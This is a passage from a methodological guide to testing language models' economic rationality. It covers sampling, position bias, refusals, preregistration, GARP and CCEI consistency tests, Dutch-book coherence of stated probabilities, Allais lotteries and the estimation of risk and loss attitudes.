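Suppose a tester runs 20 scenarios 50 times each, and $\rho$ is 0.5. The design effect is 25.5, so her 1,000 answers carry about as much information as 39 independent ones. If half the answers favour the risky option, the margin of error is about 16 percentage points rather than 3. Running each scenario 500 times would raise the effective sample size only from 39 to 40, whereas doubling the number of scenarios would double the effective sample size. Treating answers as independent can overstate the sample size even more in practice. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits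 a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of harmful behaviour in language models, estimates that doing so would have inflated one of its samples more than a hundredfold.

For claims about language models in general, the sample size that matters is the number of models. *GYROval* warns that with 11 to 20 models, tests designed to give false positives 5% of the time give them 8% to 12% of the time. Developers also tend to release models in families, which makes them less independent.

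### Repeat the questions

The number of repeats needed depends on the smallest difference the study should detect. Wang and colleagues calculated that they needed 24 runs per condition in the risk task and 18 in the sharing task to detect a difference of 0.01 in the CCEI, and ran 100. Buchanan and Foster queried most closed models 20 to 50 times per choice. Close choices need the most repeats because the standard error is largest when the model picks each option half the time.

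A pilot can show when more repeats stop being useful. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) resampled earlier data to compare 30 simulated participants per model with 60. The standard errors were about 1.4 times larger with 30, as statistical theory predicts, but they were so small that doubling the sample typically reduced them by only 0.5% of the value being estimated.

### Swap the order and labels

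Position bias is a tendency to choose an option because of its place or label in the list. It can affect any choice from a list, including a choice between job applicants. Buchanan and Foster correct for it by showing each pair of options in both orders. Let $\Delta u$ be the score of the option labelled A minus the score of the option labelled B, and $\Delta u'$ the same gap after the options swap places. If $v$ is the model's preference for the option that was originally A, and $\alpha$ is the premium for being in position A, then $\Delta u = v + \alpha$ and $\Delta u' = -v + \alpha$. This gives:

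$$v = \frac{\Delta u - \Delta u'}{2}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\Delta u + \Delta u'}{2}$$

Suppose A leads B by 1.4 in the first order, and the original A leads by only 0.2 after the swap. The preference is (1.4 + 0.2)/2 = 0.8, and the position premium is (1.4 − 0.2)/2 = 0.6. At a temperature of 1, the first order alone would suggest that the model prefers the original A 80% of the time, but the corrected figure is 69%. If the preference had been only 0.4 with the same premium, the model would have favoured whichever option came first.

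For a closed model, the tester can estimate each gap from the answers. If the model chooses A in 80 of 100 calls, the gap is ln(80/20), or about 1.4. The formula gives no finite value if every answer is the same, so the tester needs more calls or a statistical model fitted to many pairs at once.

Buchanan and Foster always listed A first, so their premium combines the effects of label and position. A tester who wants to separate the two effects can also run prompts that list B first. Ten options have more than 3.6 million possible orders, so for long lists she should randomize the order for each call.

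An option's position in the prompt matters most when the options are close in value. In seven open-weight models that answered without reasoning, position determined 42% of the choices between portfolios of about equal value, but none of the choices in which one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk. A test that includes only easy choices will therefore miss the effect.

### Paraphrase the prompt

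A result that depends on one particular wording may not hold when the model is put to use. Buchanan and Foster tried three wordings, and the estimated penalty on risk for Ministral 3 8B fell by more than half when they presented the options as a compact table. The tester should write several versions of the prompt with the same meaning and report the range of results along with the average. Versions that change whether the same outcomes are described as gains or losses belong in a separate test of framing.

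### Record refusals and invalid answers

Some models refuse to choose, ignore the required format or give impossible answers, such as an allocation that adds up to more than 100 points. Researchers often discard these answers and keep prompting until they have enough valid ones. Only four of the twelve studies in Wang and colleagues' review reported how many invalid answers there were.

Discarding refusals can bias the result. Suppose that out of 100 calls, 40 choose A, 20 choose B and 40 refuse. A gets 67% of the valid answers, but its share of all 100 could be anywhere from 40% to 80%, depending on what the model would have chosen in the other 40. The tester should report all three counts and not count a question about the client's attitude to risk as a refusal.

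Bini and colleagues told models to always give a concrete number in two tasks where the models sometimes refused. This produces more usable data but removes refusals that users may encounter.

### Fix the analysis in advance

Prompts are easy to change, so a tester can keep trying new ones until she gets the result she expects. Ludwig and colleagues had five OpenAI models, including the reasoning models GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano, label financial headlines as good or bad news using nine prompts, then compared the labels with later stock returns. The size and even the direction of the relationship depended on the model and prompt. A tester who tries 20 independent comparisons at the usual 5% threshold has a 64% chance of at least one false positive if none of the effects is real.

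Before collecting the main data, researchers should write down the models, prompts, unit of analysis, number of repeats, rules for invalid answers and main comparison. They can use a pilot to improve the prompts' wording, but should then test the revised wording on new scenarios. If they plan many comparisons, they should correct for multiple testing, as Wang and colleagues did.

### One-token answers and free reasoning

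The plan should also specify whether the model reasons before it answers. One-token answers take little compute and are easy to score, but they measure only the model's default leaning. When the model reasons first, the tester has to sample many complete answers to estimate the probability of each choice, even if the model is open-weight.

Reasoning does not necessarily make choices more reliable. When Buchanan and Foster had four small models explain their reasoning before choosing, position bias grew in all of them. The premium for position A rose from 0.17 to 2.63 in Llama 3.1 8B. In Qwen3 8B it went from 0.31 to −1.14, so the model came to favour position B. Part of the increase reflects larger score gaps overall. But relative to the weight Llama gave to returns, position A was worth about 4.5 percentage points of expected return without reasoning and 14.4 with it.

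These models were told to explain themselves, so the findings may not apply to models trained to reason. A tester should therefore use the mode the model will use in deployment. For a reasoning model, she should record any setting that controls how long it reasons and count an answer as invalid if the model reaches its token limit before choosing. If the model will sometimes answer at once and sometimes reason first, she should test both modes and report the results separately.

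## Testing consistency with budget choices and stated probabilities

Consistency tests compare a model's answers only with one another, so they need no answer key. Andrews proposes three such tests, each based on a theorem that identifies exactly which sets of answers a rational agent could have given. If a model passes one, no further analysis of the same answers could show that it was irrational by that standard.

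| What the model does | What a pass means | Measure of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Spends budgets on goods at changing prices | Some utility function explains the choices | 1 − CCEI |
| States probabilities for related events | Some probability distribution fits the answers | Guaranteed loss per unit staked |
| Buys claims that pay out in different events | One set of probabilities and one utility function together explain the choices | 1 − E, explained below |

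### Budget choices and GARP

Suppose a purchasing model has 100 points to spend on apples and pears. Apples cost 1 point and pears 2, and the model buys 20 apples and 40 pears. Later, apples cost 2 points and pears 1, and it buys 40 apples and 20 pears.

At the first prices, the second bundle would have cost 40 + 2 × 20 = 80 points. The model could have bought it and had 20 points left for more fruit, so its choice reveals a strict preference for the first bundle. At the second prices, the first bundle would have cost 2 × 20 + 40 = 80 points, so the later choice reveals the opposite preference. If more fruit is better, no utility function explains both purchases.

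To state the rule in general, let $x_t$ be the bundle bought in round $t$ and $p_t$ the prices in that round, so that $p_t \cdot x_s$ is what bundle $x_s$ would cost at those prices. Bundle $x_t$ is directly revealed preferred to $x_s$ if the model chose it when it could have afforded $x_s$:

$$p_t \cdot x_s \le p_t \cdot x_t$$

Bundle $x_t$ is revealed preferred to $x_s$ if a chain of such comparisons leads from one to the other. The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) requires that whenever $x_t$ is revealed preferred to $x_s$,

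$$p_s \cdot x_t \ge p_s \cdot x_s$$

If the model's choices rank bundle A at least as high as bundle B, then to be consistent it must never buy B when A costs less.

Now suppose the model had bought 60 apples and 20 pears at the first prices, and 20 apples and 60 pears at the second. Each bundle would have cost 140 points at the other's prices, more than the model could spend, so the purchases are consistent with GARP.

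With three or more goods, a contradiction can also run through a chain of choices. In this example, a shopper with £22 buys apples, pears and plums in three different weeks. The last three columns show what each week's bundle would cost at each week's prices.

| Prices of apples, pears, plums | Bundle bought | Cost of (4, 1, 1) | Cost of (1, 4, 1) | Cost of (1, 1, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £4, £1, £5 | (4, 1, 1) | £22 | £13 | £25 |
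| £5, £4, £1 | (1, 4, 1) | £25 | £22 | £13 |
| £1, £5, £4 | (1, 1, 4) | £13 | £25 | £22 |

The shopper's purchases reveal a preference for the apple bundle over the pear bundle, the pear bundle over the plum bundle, and the plum bundle over the apple bundle. These preferences are inconsistent as a set, although no two of the purchases contradict each other.

### Afriat's theorem

In 1967, the economist Sydney Afriat proved that the following statements are equivalent:

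1. The choices satisfy GARP.
2. There are numbers $u_t$ and $\lambda_t > 0$ for which $u_s - u_t \le \lambda_t\, p_t \cdot (x_s - x_t)$ for every pair of rounds.
3. Some continuous, increasing and concave utility function explains all the choices.

With a concave utility function, each extra unit adds no more utility than the one before. Here $u_t$ is the utility of the bundle bought in round $t$, and $\lambda_t$ is the extra utility from one more point of budget in that round.

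A computer can search for these numbers directly. For the purchases that failed GARP, the inequalities are $u_2 - u_1 \le -20\lambda_1$ and $u_1 - u_2 \le -20\lambda_2$. Adding them gives $0 \le -20(\lambda_1 + \lambda_2)$, which is impossible because both $\lambda$s are positive. For the purchases that passed, the right-hand sides are $40\lambda_1$ and $40\lambda_2$, so setting $u_1 = u_2$ satisfies both inequalities.

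The theorem guarantees that a suitable utility function exists, but many different functions may explain the same choices, and some correspond to very simple rules. For example, a model that always spends 50 points on each fruit satisfies GARP at any prices, because its choices maximize a utility function equal to the product of the two quantities. Passing the test therefore doesn't show that the model weighed up the options.

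### The Critical Cost Efficiency Index

One careless choice can be enough to break GARP, so testers usually report how close the choices come to satisfying it. The Critical Cost Efficiency Index (CCEI), which Afriat introduced in 1973, does this by ignoring small contradictions. For a number $e$ between 0 and 1, bundle $x_t$ now counts as directly revealed preferred to $x_s$ only if

$$p_t \cdot x_s \le e\, p_t \cdot x_t$$

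The CCEI is the largest $e$ at which no contradiction remains. In the example with apples and pears, each bundle cost 80 points at the other's prices. The contradiction remains whenever 100$e$ is more than 80, so the CCEI is 0.8. For the three weeks of shopping, it is 13/22, or about 0.59.

The CCEI can equal 1 even when choices violate GARP. This can happen when a bundle costs exactly the whole budget at another round's prices. Suppose the model's second purchase had been 33⅓ apples and 33⅓ pears. This bundle would have cost exactly 100 points at the first prices, while the first bundle costs 80 at the second prices, so GARP fails. But lowering $e$ even slightly below 1 removes the comparison at the first prices, so the CCEI is 1. Andrews proves that such ties have zero probability if the tester draws prices independently from a continuous range and the model always spends its whole budget.

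### How GPT-3.5 and later models scored

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, gave budget tests to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which did not reason before answering. In each of 25 rounds, it divided 100 points between two goods. The test had four versions, in which the goods were two risky assets, payments now and in a month, payments to itself and to another person, or meat and tomatoes. They ran each version 100 times at a temperature of 0, and gave the same tasks to 347 people in the United States. The table shows average CCEI scores.

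| Task | GPT-3.5, standard prompt | People, standard prompt | GPT-3.5, reworded prices | GPT-3.5, eleven listed options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.998 | 0.980 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Time | 0.997 | 0.985 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Sharing | 0.997 | 0.967 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Food | 0.999 | 0.963 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

With the standard prompt, between 81 and 95 of the 100 runs in each task satisfied GARP exactly. GPT-3.5 responded to prices rather than just splitting its points equally. The estimates for the risk task imply that when one asset cost half as much as the other, the model spent about twice as many points on it.

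GPT-3.5's consistency scores fell when Chen and colleagues stated the same prices differently. The standard prompt gave the number of units that one point would buy, and the reworded prompt gave the number of points that one unit cost. With the reworded prompt, 88% of runs in the sharing task scored below 0.9. GPT-3.5 had almost always bought relatively less of a good as its relative price rose, but after the rewording this pattern nearly disappeared in the risk and time tasks and reversed in the sharing task. People also became less consistent, but by a smaller amount.

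Chen and colleagues suggest that when the wording was unfamiliar, GPT-3.5 fell back on common phrases such as "50-50 split" for dividing points or "all or nothing" for choosing from a list, but they did not test this explanation. A model that always followed one such rule would have scored 1, so the low scores imply that GPT-3.5 did not stick to a single rule.

Some later models lack at least one of these weaknesses. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, listing the options made the two small models less consistent, but not GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3. When the options weren't listed, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were more consistent than Chen and colleagues' human participants, while the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B was less consistent than those participants in the risk task. None of these models reasoned before answering.

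### How often random choices would pass

A high score means little if random choices would also earn one. Suppose a program spends a random share of its budget on each fruit in the first example. It breaks GARP only if it spends less than a third of its points on the cheaper fruit in both rounds. The chance of that is 1/3 × 1/3, so the program passes 89% of the time, and passing a two-round test is weak evidence of consistent choice.

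Random choices are more likely to contradict one another when there are more rounds. Chen and colleagues simulated random choices over their 25 rounds, and 99.9% of the simulated participants violated GARP, so GPT-3.5's high scores were not due to an easy test.

The number of rounds also affects how people score. *GARP-EFM* (Aguiar and Kashaev, 2026) uses data from 154 people who each made 50 budget choices. Only 20 satisfied GARP, and the average CCEI was 0.870, well below the averages for Chen and colleagues' participants. A tester comparing a model with people should give both the same budgets.

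With only two goods, any violation of GARP must include a direct contradiction between two purchases, so these tests also cannot show whether a model avoids the longer chains of inconsistent choices that can arise with three or more goods. A model that buys office supplies, for example, chooses among hundreds of products. Andrews suggests that GARP tests may be more demanding in richer settings, where a language model can supply far more data than a human participant.

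Adding goods without adding rounds has the opposite effect. Crawford and Tian (2026) prove in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* that, for a fixed number of rounds, the share of random choices that satisfy GARP approaches 100% exponentially fast as the number of goods grows. A contradiction requires a shopper to concentrate her spending on goods that are cheap in another round, and random spending is usually spread too thinly across many goods for this to happen.

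Random choices often pass consistency tests even with a moderate number of goods. In simulations with prices that varied as much as those in US grocery data, more than 90% of random choices passed a ten-round test with nine goods. With 20 goods, 95% passed even a 50-round test. Fewer passed when budgets were drawn as in a widely used laboratory experiment, but 60% still passed a 25-round test with 20 goods.

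Crawford and Tian examined two possible remedies:

- **Grouping the goods.** With 24 goods and ten rounds, 99.96% of random choices passed. When the choices also had to be consistent within each of six groups of four goods, and the model's preferences within a group could not depend on what it bought elsewhere, at most 7% passed. But a model that fails this stricter test may simply have preferences that link the groups. For example, it may buy more printer paper when it buys a printer.
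- **Adapting the budgets.** The tester can set each new budget so that the previous bundle is just affordable. This made the test easier to pass in the simulations. With ten goods and 20 rounds, 97% of random choices passed, compared with 77% when prices were drawn without this adjustment. It also creates the exact ties that distort the CCEI.

With any design, the tester should first run random choices through the budgets the model will face, and report their pass rate next to the model's score.

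### What a CCEI of 0.8 means

Echenique (2021), in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, questions whether a CCEI of 0.8 means that a consumer wasted 20% of her budget, as many economists interpret it. She wasted money only if she could have reached some goal for less money. Her utility cannot be that goal, because no utility function explains her choices.

The CCEI also doesn't measure how much less a consumer could have paid for the same goods. In one of Echenique's examples, a consumer spends 1 on each of two bundles, bought at different prices. The first bundle would have cost 0.8 at the second prices, and the second would have cost 0.5 at the first prices. The CCEI is 0.8, which would suggest a saving of 20%. But if she had bought each bundle at the other's prices, she would have paid 1.3 in total instead of 2, a saving of 35%.

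Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, defend the CCEI with a more careful interpretation. If a consumer's CCEI is 0.9, then under any utility function, she could have reached the same utility for about 10% less in at least one round. There is also a utility function under which she could not have saved much more than 10% in any round. *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv, Polisson and Quah, 2026) likewise interprets a CCEI of 0.9 as wasting up to 10% of the budget.

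The CCEI therefore depends on the worst contradictions rather than an average over all rounds. A single bad purchase could give a purchasing model a CCEI of 0.9, so a company that spends £1 million through a model with that score has not necessarily lost £100,000.

For the same reason, agents can get the same score on the index even if one has much more stable preferences than the other. Echenique imagines two shoppers, Alice and Bob, who each switch between two sets of preferences. Under one set, they spend 10% of the budget on the first good, and under the other, 90%. Alice uses the first set in nine periods out of ten, whereas Bob alternates between the two. Both have a CCEI of 0.8.

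A tester can tell Alice and Bob apart by also reporting the Houtman–Maks index, which is based on the largest set of choices that together satisfy GARP. Removing one of Alice's ten choices makes the rest consistent, but Bob's require removing five. The tester can also report a money pump index, which measures how much money a trader could make by exploiting the inconsistent choices. This index is positive whenever GARP fails, so it detects violations even when there are ties, but a tiny change in a purchase can make it jump.

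None of these measures detects badly timed purchases. Polisson and Quah describe a consumer who buys one unit of each of two goods when both cost 1, and later buys two units of each when both cost 2. She spends 2 and then 8, and could have saved 2 by buying the larger bundle first. Her choices satisfy GARP because the test takes her total spending in each period as given. She may have had a reason to buy more in the second period, such as a festival. A company that wants its model to stock up when prices are low needs to test that separately.

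### Personas and moral choices

Wen (2025), in *Economic Rationality under Specialization*, found that o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, chose much less consistently when instructed to take on a professional role. On Chen and colleagues' budget task, its average CCEI was 0.916 as a basic assistant, 0.298 as an economist and 0.127 as a biotechnology expert.

These numbers need checking before anyone relies on them. Wen gives the average CCEI of Chen and colleagues' GPT-3.5 as 0.873, but Chen and colleagues reported at least 0.997 in every task. The basic assistant violated GARP in 99 of 100 runs, so the inconsistency occurred even without a professional persona. The lowest score, 0.127, is also hard to explain. A model that spends its whole budget on two goods can score that low only if the price of each good varies about eightfold between rounds and the model spends nearly everything on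 whichever good is relatively expensive. An error in the data or the calculation could more easily produce such a score.

By contrast, Chen and colleagues found that specifying gender, age, education or ethnicity made no difference to GPT-3.5's consistency, and Wang and colleagues' personas, which included occupations, had no significant effect either. Neither study tested a reasoning model, so Wen's result could still be specific to o1-mini. If a deployed system uses a persona, the tester should include it in the budget test and check the raw choices whenever the score falls below that of random choices.

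*The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (Seror, 2025) also applies GARP, but to moral questions instead of purchases. Seror asked 39 models five questions, such as whether it is acceptable to withhold the truth to spare someone's feelings. The models answered each question on a scale from 0 to 5. In each of 160 rounds, they had to choose one set of five answers from a limited list, which served as the budget. A model might, for example, have to accept a less preferred answer on privacy to get the answer it prefers on honesty.

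No model satisfied GARP fully, so Seror compared each model's consistency score with those of 1,000 sets of random choices from the same lists. Seven models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Sonnet and the very small Llama 3.2 1B, scored higher than at least 95% of the random sets. If all 39 models had chosen at random, about two would be expected to do so. This is evidence that some of these 2024 models were somewhat consistent on moral questions, but the other 32 could not be distinguished from random choice at that threshold.

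Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, concludes from such studies that GARP tests help diagnose a trained system but don't show that it has a stable utility function. Results change with the prompt, the model, its version and the type of decision.

### Stated probabilities and Dutch books

Stated probabilities can be tested in a similar way. Suppose a model puts the probability of rain tomorrow at 0.6 and the probability of no rain at 0.5. If it treats these as fair prices, it will pay 60p for a ticket that returns £1 if it rains and 50p for one that returns £1 if it doesn't. It pays £1.10 and gets back £1 whatever the weather. This pair of bets is a Dutch book, and the loss is 10p on total stakes of £2, or 0.05 per unit staked.

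The inconsistency can cost money even if nobody sells such tickets. A shop that asked the model for the chance of rain when ordering umbrellas, and for the chance of dry weather when ordering sun cream, would order too much of at least one.

In the 1930s, the mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that no Dutch book exists against a set of stated probabilities if and only if they fit some genuine probability distribution. Andrews uses this theorem to measure incoherence. Let $p_i$ be the model's probability for event $E_i$, and $b_i$ the stake of a bettor who trades with it. The stake is positive if the bettor buys the ticket from the model and negative if she sells it. The measure is the largest profit she can guarantee:

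$$L(p) = \max_b \min_\omega \sum_i b_i\big(\mathbf{1}_{E_i}(\omega) - p_i\big), \qquad \sum_i |b_i| \le 1$$

Here $\omega$ is a possible state of the world, and $\mathbf{1}_{E_i}(\omega)$ is 1 if event $E_i$ happens in that state and 0 if it doesn't. In the weather example, the bettor sells half a ticket of each kind and makes 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.05 whether it rains or stays dry. Linear programming finds the best stakes. $L(p)$ is zero exactly when the probabilities are coherent.

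This calculation can detect errors that simple checks miss. Suppose exactly one of three suppliers, A, B and C, will win a contract. A model gives a probability of 0.6 to each of three statements: the winner is A or B, the winner is B or C, and the winner is A or C. No two of these answers conflict, but two of the three statements will be true whoever wins. Suppose the model sells a ticket on each statement for £0.60 that pays £1 if the statement is true. A bettor can buy all three for £1.80 and collect £2, a guaranteed profit of £0.20, or about 0.07 per unit staked if each ticket's £1 payout is counted as its stake.

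To prepare such a test, the tester lists the possible outcomes, builds events from them and asks the model for the probability of each event. Andrews recommends having the model keep the same role throughout, such as weather forecaster, because probabilities given in different roles need not agree.

The tester should also separate incoherence from sampling noise by asking each question many times and averaging the answers. The average of coherent sets of probabilities is itself coherent, so if the averages still permit a Dutch book, randomness in the individual answers is unlikely to be the cause. She should report the figure for single answers too, because a principal who asks only once will get an answer that includes the noise.

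### Incoherent forecasts and errors with Bayes' rule

Language models have often failed tests of this kind. According to Andrews's review, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) found that the probability judgments of several model families were systematically incoherent. Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper (2025) showed that a trader could exploit such judgments with Dutch books.

Paleka and colleagues (2025) tested models' forecasts of logically related events, such as an event and its opposite, or two events separately and together. They measured how much repairing the contradictions was guaranteed to improve a model's forecasting score, whatever the outcomes. The contradictions were substantial even in models that used extended reasoning, though the study predates the models of 2026. They also found that consistency predicted accuracy, so a tester can learn something about forecasts of next year's events without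 waiting a year. A consistent forecaster may still be wrong.

Coherence also applies to how beliefs change. A forecaster who puts the chance of a recession at 60% today should not expect to put it at 70% tomorrow, because that expectation is already a reason to raise her estimate. Kim and colleagues (2026) found that language models violate this condition when researchers repeatedly sample their predictions.

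Qiu and colleagues (2026) found that language models also failed to apply Bayes' rule correctly, and that training them on a Bayesian model's predictions greatly improved their performance. A tester can detect some such failures without working out the correct answer. Suppose a model estimates that 10% of job applicants are suitable, that 26% pass a screening test, and that 80% of those who pass are suitable. The last two figures imply that about 21% of all applicants (0.26 × 0.8) are both suitable and pass, which is impossible if only 10% are suitable.

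A model can avoid this contradiction and still update wrongly. If it had said that 35% of those who passed were suitable, the implied share would be about 9%, which is possible. But if the prompt states that 80% of suitable and 20% of unsuitable applicants pass, Bayes' rule gives 31% rather than 35%. When the prompt supplies all the figures, the tester should therefore also compare the model's answer with the exact one.

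### Testing beliefs and utility together

A model can satisfy GARP and state coherent probabilities but still make choices that no single set of beliefs explains. In 2015, the economists Federico Echenique and Kota Saito devised a test for this. The model buys tickets that pay out in different events, and the tester checks whether one set of probabilities and one concave utility function explain all its purchases.

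Suppose a model has 100 points to spend on tickets that each pay 1 point, either if it rains or if it stays dry:

- In round 1, both kinds of ticket cost 1 point. The model buys 60 rain tickets and 40 dry tickets.
- In round 2, rain tickets cost 1 point and dry tickets cost 2. The model buys 20 rain tickets and 40 dry tickets.

The purchases satisfy GARP. The second bundle would have cost only 60 points in round 1, but the first would have cost 140 in round 2, so choosing the second bundle in round 2 did not reverse the model's earlier preference. The model could also state coherent probabilities, such as 0.6 for rain and 0.4 for dry weather.

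However, no single belief about the weather explains both rounds. In round 1, the model bought more rain tickets than dry tickets at equal prices, which makes sense only if it treats rain as at least as likely as dry weather. In round 2, it bought more dry tickets even though they cost twice as much, which makes sense only if it treats dry weather as at least twice as likely as rain.

Echenique and Saito's general condition compares pairs of payouts in which the model bought more of one than of the other. The tester selects pairs so that each event and each round appears as often on the larger side as on the smaller side, which cancels out differences in probability and budget. She then divides the price of the larger payout by the price of the smaller one in each pair. The product of these ratios must not exceed 1. In this example, the pairs are 60 rain tickets against 40 dry ones in round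 1, and 40 dry tickets against 20 rain ones in round 2. The price ratios are 1 and 2, so their product is 2 and the model fails the test.

Andrews turns this into a score, $E$, that works like the CCEI. A comparison counts only if the larger payout, multiplied by $e$, still exceeds the smaller one, and $E$ is the largest $e$ at which the choices pass. In the example, 60 times $e$ exceeds 40 until $e$ falls to two-thirds. The comparison from round 1 then no longer counts and the contradiction disappears, so $E$ is about 0.67.

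Andrews found no study that had applied this test to language models by August 2026. The closest is probably Buchanan and Foster's work on portfolio choice, which tests whether a model's choices fit one utility function. Their prompts state the return and risk of each portfolio, so the models don't need to form their own beliefs. Echenique and Saito infer beliefs from purchases, so their test also doesn't show whether a model acts on the probabilities it states.

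This form of the test counts ambiguity aversion as an error. It also rejects some agents who value money more in one event than another, such as a client with a leaking roof who needs extra cash if it rains. Economists have developed versions that allow for either pattern, and *Ever since Ellsberg* applies tests of both expected utility and ambiguity aversion to people's portfolio choices. The ticket purchases above would fail the looser versions too, because the model cut its rain tickets from 60 to 20 while keeping its dry tickets at 40, even though rain tickets had become cheaper relative to dry ones.

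## Testing choices between risky options

A model whose purchases satisfy GARP behaves as if it had a utility function, but its choices between gambles may not maximize expected utility. To do so, they must also satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom. Maurice Allais's lotteries directly test an implication of this axiom, that whatever two gambles have in common should not affect the choice between them.

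### The Allais lotteries

The tester offers two separate choices:

| Choice | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 million for certain | 10% chance of $5 million, 89% chance of $1 million, 1% chance of nothing |
| 2 | 11% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing | 10% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing |

Many people pick A in choice 1 and B in choice 2. Expected utility theory forbids this combination. If $u(x)$ is the utility of $x$ million dollars, picking A in choice 1 implies the first line below. Subtracting $0.89u(1)$ from both sides gives the second line, and adding $0.89u(0)$ gives the third:

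$$u(1) > 0.10\,u(5) + 0.89\,u(1) + 0.01\,u(0)$$
$$0.11\,u(1) > 0.10\,u(5) + 0.01\,u(0)$$
$$0.11\,u(1) + 0.89\,u(0) > 0.10\,u(5) + 0.90\,u(0)$$

The two sides of the third line are the expected utilities of A and B in choice 2. So anyone who prefers A in choice 1 must also prefer A in choice 2, whatever their utility function.

These lotteries are famous, so the tester should change the numbers and the setting. Suppose a purchasing model must choose between two suppliers. Supplier A saves the company £40,000 for certain. Supplier B has a 20% chance of saving £60,000, a 75% chance of saving £40,000, and a 5% chance of saving nothing. The second choice removes a 75% chance of saving £40,000 from both options, so Supplier A now has a 25% chance of saving £40,000 and Supplier B has a 20% chance of saving £60,000.

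The tester asks each question many times, in new sessions and with the options in both orders. If the model's scores are proportional to expected utility, the gap between A and B is the same in both choices, so the model should pick A equally often. If it picks A in 80 of 100 runs of the first choice and 30 of 100 runs of the second, the difference is about eight standard errors. A drop from 80 to 65 would be weaker evidence against expected utility, because the size of a model's score gaps can vary between prompts. That variation is less likely to explain a change in which option the model usually picks.

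A model that maximises its average payoff will easily pass this test. In the supplier example, B saves £2,000 more on average in both choices, so the model picks B twice. Lowering the top prize to £50,000 makes the averages equal, so the model can no longer choose by comparing them.

Some people don't regard the Allais pattern as a mistake. Someone who picks B in choice 1 and gets nothing knows she gave up a certain million, whereas choice 2 offers no certain million to give up. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) shows that the pattern can satisfy independence if utility also depends on what the agent would have received from other options. A client may reasonably want to avoid regret, but a company has less reason to pay for a purchasing model that chooses as if it wanted to avoid regret.

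In the St. Petersburg game, another classic puzzle, players say how much they would pay to play instead of choosing between options. Someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the prize starts at £2 and doubles with each further toss. The average prize is infinite, yet people offer only small sums. A model could copy a small bid from its training text, so *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (2026) also examines how models' bids change when the game changes. For example, ending the game after ten tosses reduces the average prize to £10.

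### Estimating attitudes to risk, probability and loss

Passing the Allais test shows that a model's choices are consistent with expected utility, but not how much risk it will take. To estimate this, the tester offers many choices between a sure amount $S$ and a gamble that pays $G$ with probability $p$ and otherwise nothing. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, use a formula of this form for the probability that the model takes the gamble:

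$$P = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\!\big(-k\,[\,w(p)\,G^{a} - S^{a}\,] - b\big)}, \qquad w(p) = \exp\!\big(-\delta(-\ln p)^{\gamma}\big)$$

The exponent $a$ measures attitude to risk. A value of 1 means that twice the money has twice the utility, and a value below 1 implies risk aversion. Suppose a model weights each outcome by its stated probability and is indifferent between £40 for certain and a 50% chance of £100. Then $40^a = 0.5 \times 100^a$, so $a$ is about 0.76.

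The economist Drazen Prelec proposed the function $w(p)$, which describes probability weighting. If $\gamma$ and $\delta$ both equal 1, the model uses probabilities as stated. If $\gamma$ is 0.65 instead, it treats a 1% chance as about 7% and a 99% chance as about 95%. This can produce the Allais pattern, because it exaggerates the 1% chance of nothing in choice 1. The other parameters are $k$, which measures how sharply the model responds to differences in value, and $b$, which measures its general leaning towards or away from gambling.

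If the model takes gamble $j$ in $Y_j$ of $n_j$ runs, the tester looks for the parameters that make these counts most likely, which means maximising

$$\sum_j \big[\,Y_j \ln P_j + (n_j - Y_j)\ln(1 - P_j)\,\big]$$

Gambles with a single prize cannot fully separate risk attitude from probability weighting. The £40 answer above would also fit a model with $a = 1$ that treated a 50% chance as 40%. Changing the prize or the probability doesn't help, because the points of indifference depend only on the ratio $\delta/a$. The tester should add gambles with two different non-zero prizes, or fix one of the parameters and report this.

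To measure loss aversion, Tak and colleagues offered coin tosses that won $G$ or lost $L$, and fitted the probability of accepting:

$$P(\text{accept}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-b_0 - b_G G - b_L L)}, \qquad \lambda = -\frac{b_L}{b_G}$$

The loss aversion index $\lambda$ is the extra gain that compensates for one more pound of possible loss. If $b_G$ is 0.5, $b_L$ is −1 and $b_0$ is 0, then $\lambda$ is 2, and the model will risk losing £10 only for a chance to win more than £20. If $b_0$ is −2 instead, the possible win must be more than £24. The additional £4 is the same for every size of loss, so it reflects a reluctance to gamble at all.

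Fitting different formulas to the same choices can give very different parameter estimates. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) point out in *Mind the (DH) Gap!* that in gambles with only losses, doubling $\lambda$ has the same effect as doubling $k$. When they fitted a standard formula to 360 people's choices, the exponent on money was 0.04, which implies extreme risk aversion. A version that replaced $\lambda$ with separate values of $k$ for gains and losses gave an exponent of 0.87 and fitted about as well. Testers should therefore publish the choices along with the estimates.

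Ross and colleagues had attempted such estimates in 2024. They first checked whether each of nine models switched consistently between the gamble and the sure amount as that amount changed. Only GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo did, and neither is a reasoning model. They then asked each of these two models the same 56 questions 100 times. With gains, neither model distorted probabilities, and both were less risk averse than people. With losses, GPT-4 Turbo distorted probabilities more than people do and sought risk, as people tend to, whereas GPT-4 avoided it. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step made little difference.

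### What reasoning changes

Later studies of models trained to reason found a larger effect. Tak and colleagues tested several model families, including Qwen3, Olmo 3 and Llama 3.1, on the four axioms of expected utility:

- **Completeness.** The model compared the same two options in both orders. It failed if its answer changed or if it called them incomparable.
- **Transitivity.** It compared every pair from a set of three options, which could involve money or moral dilemmas.
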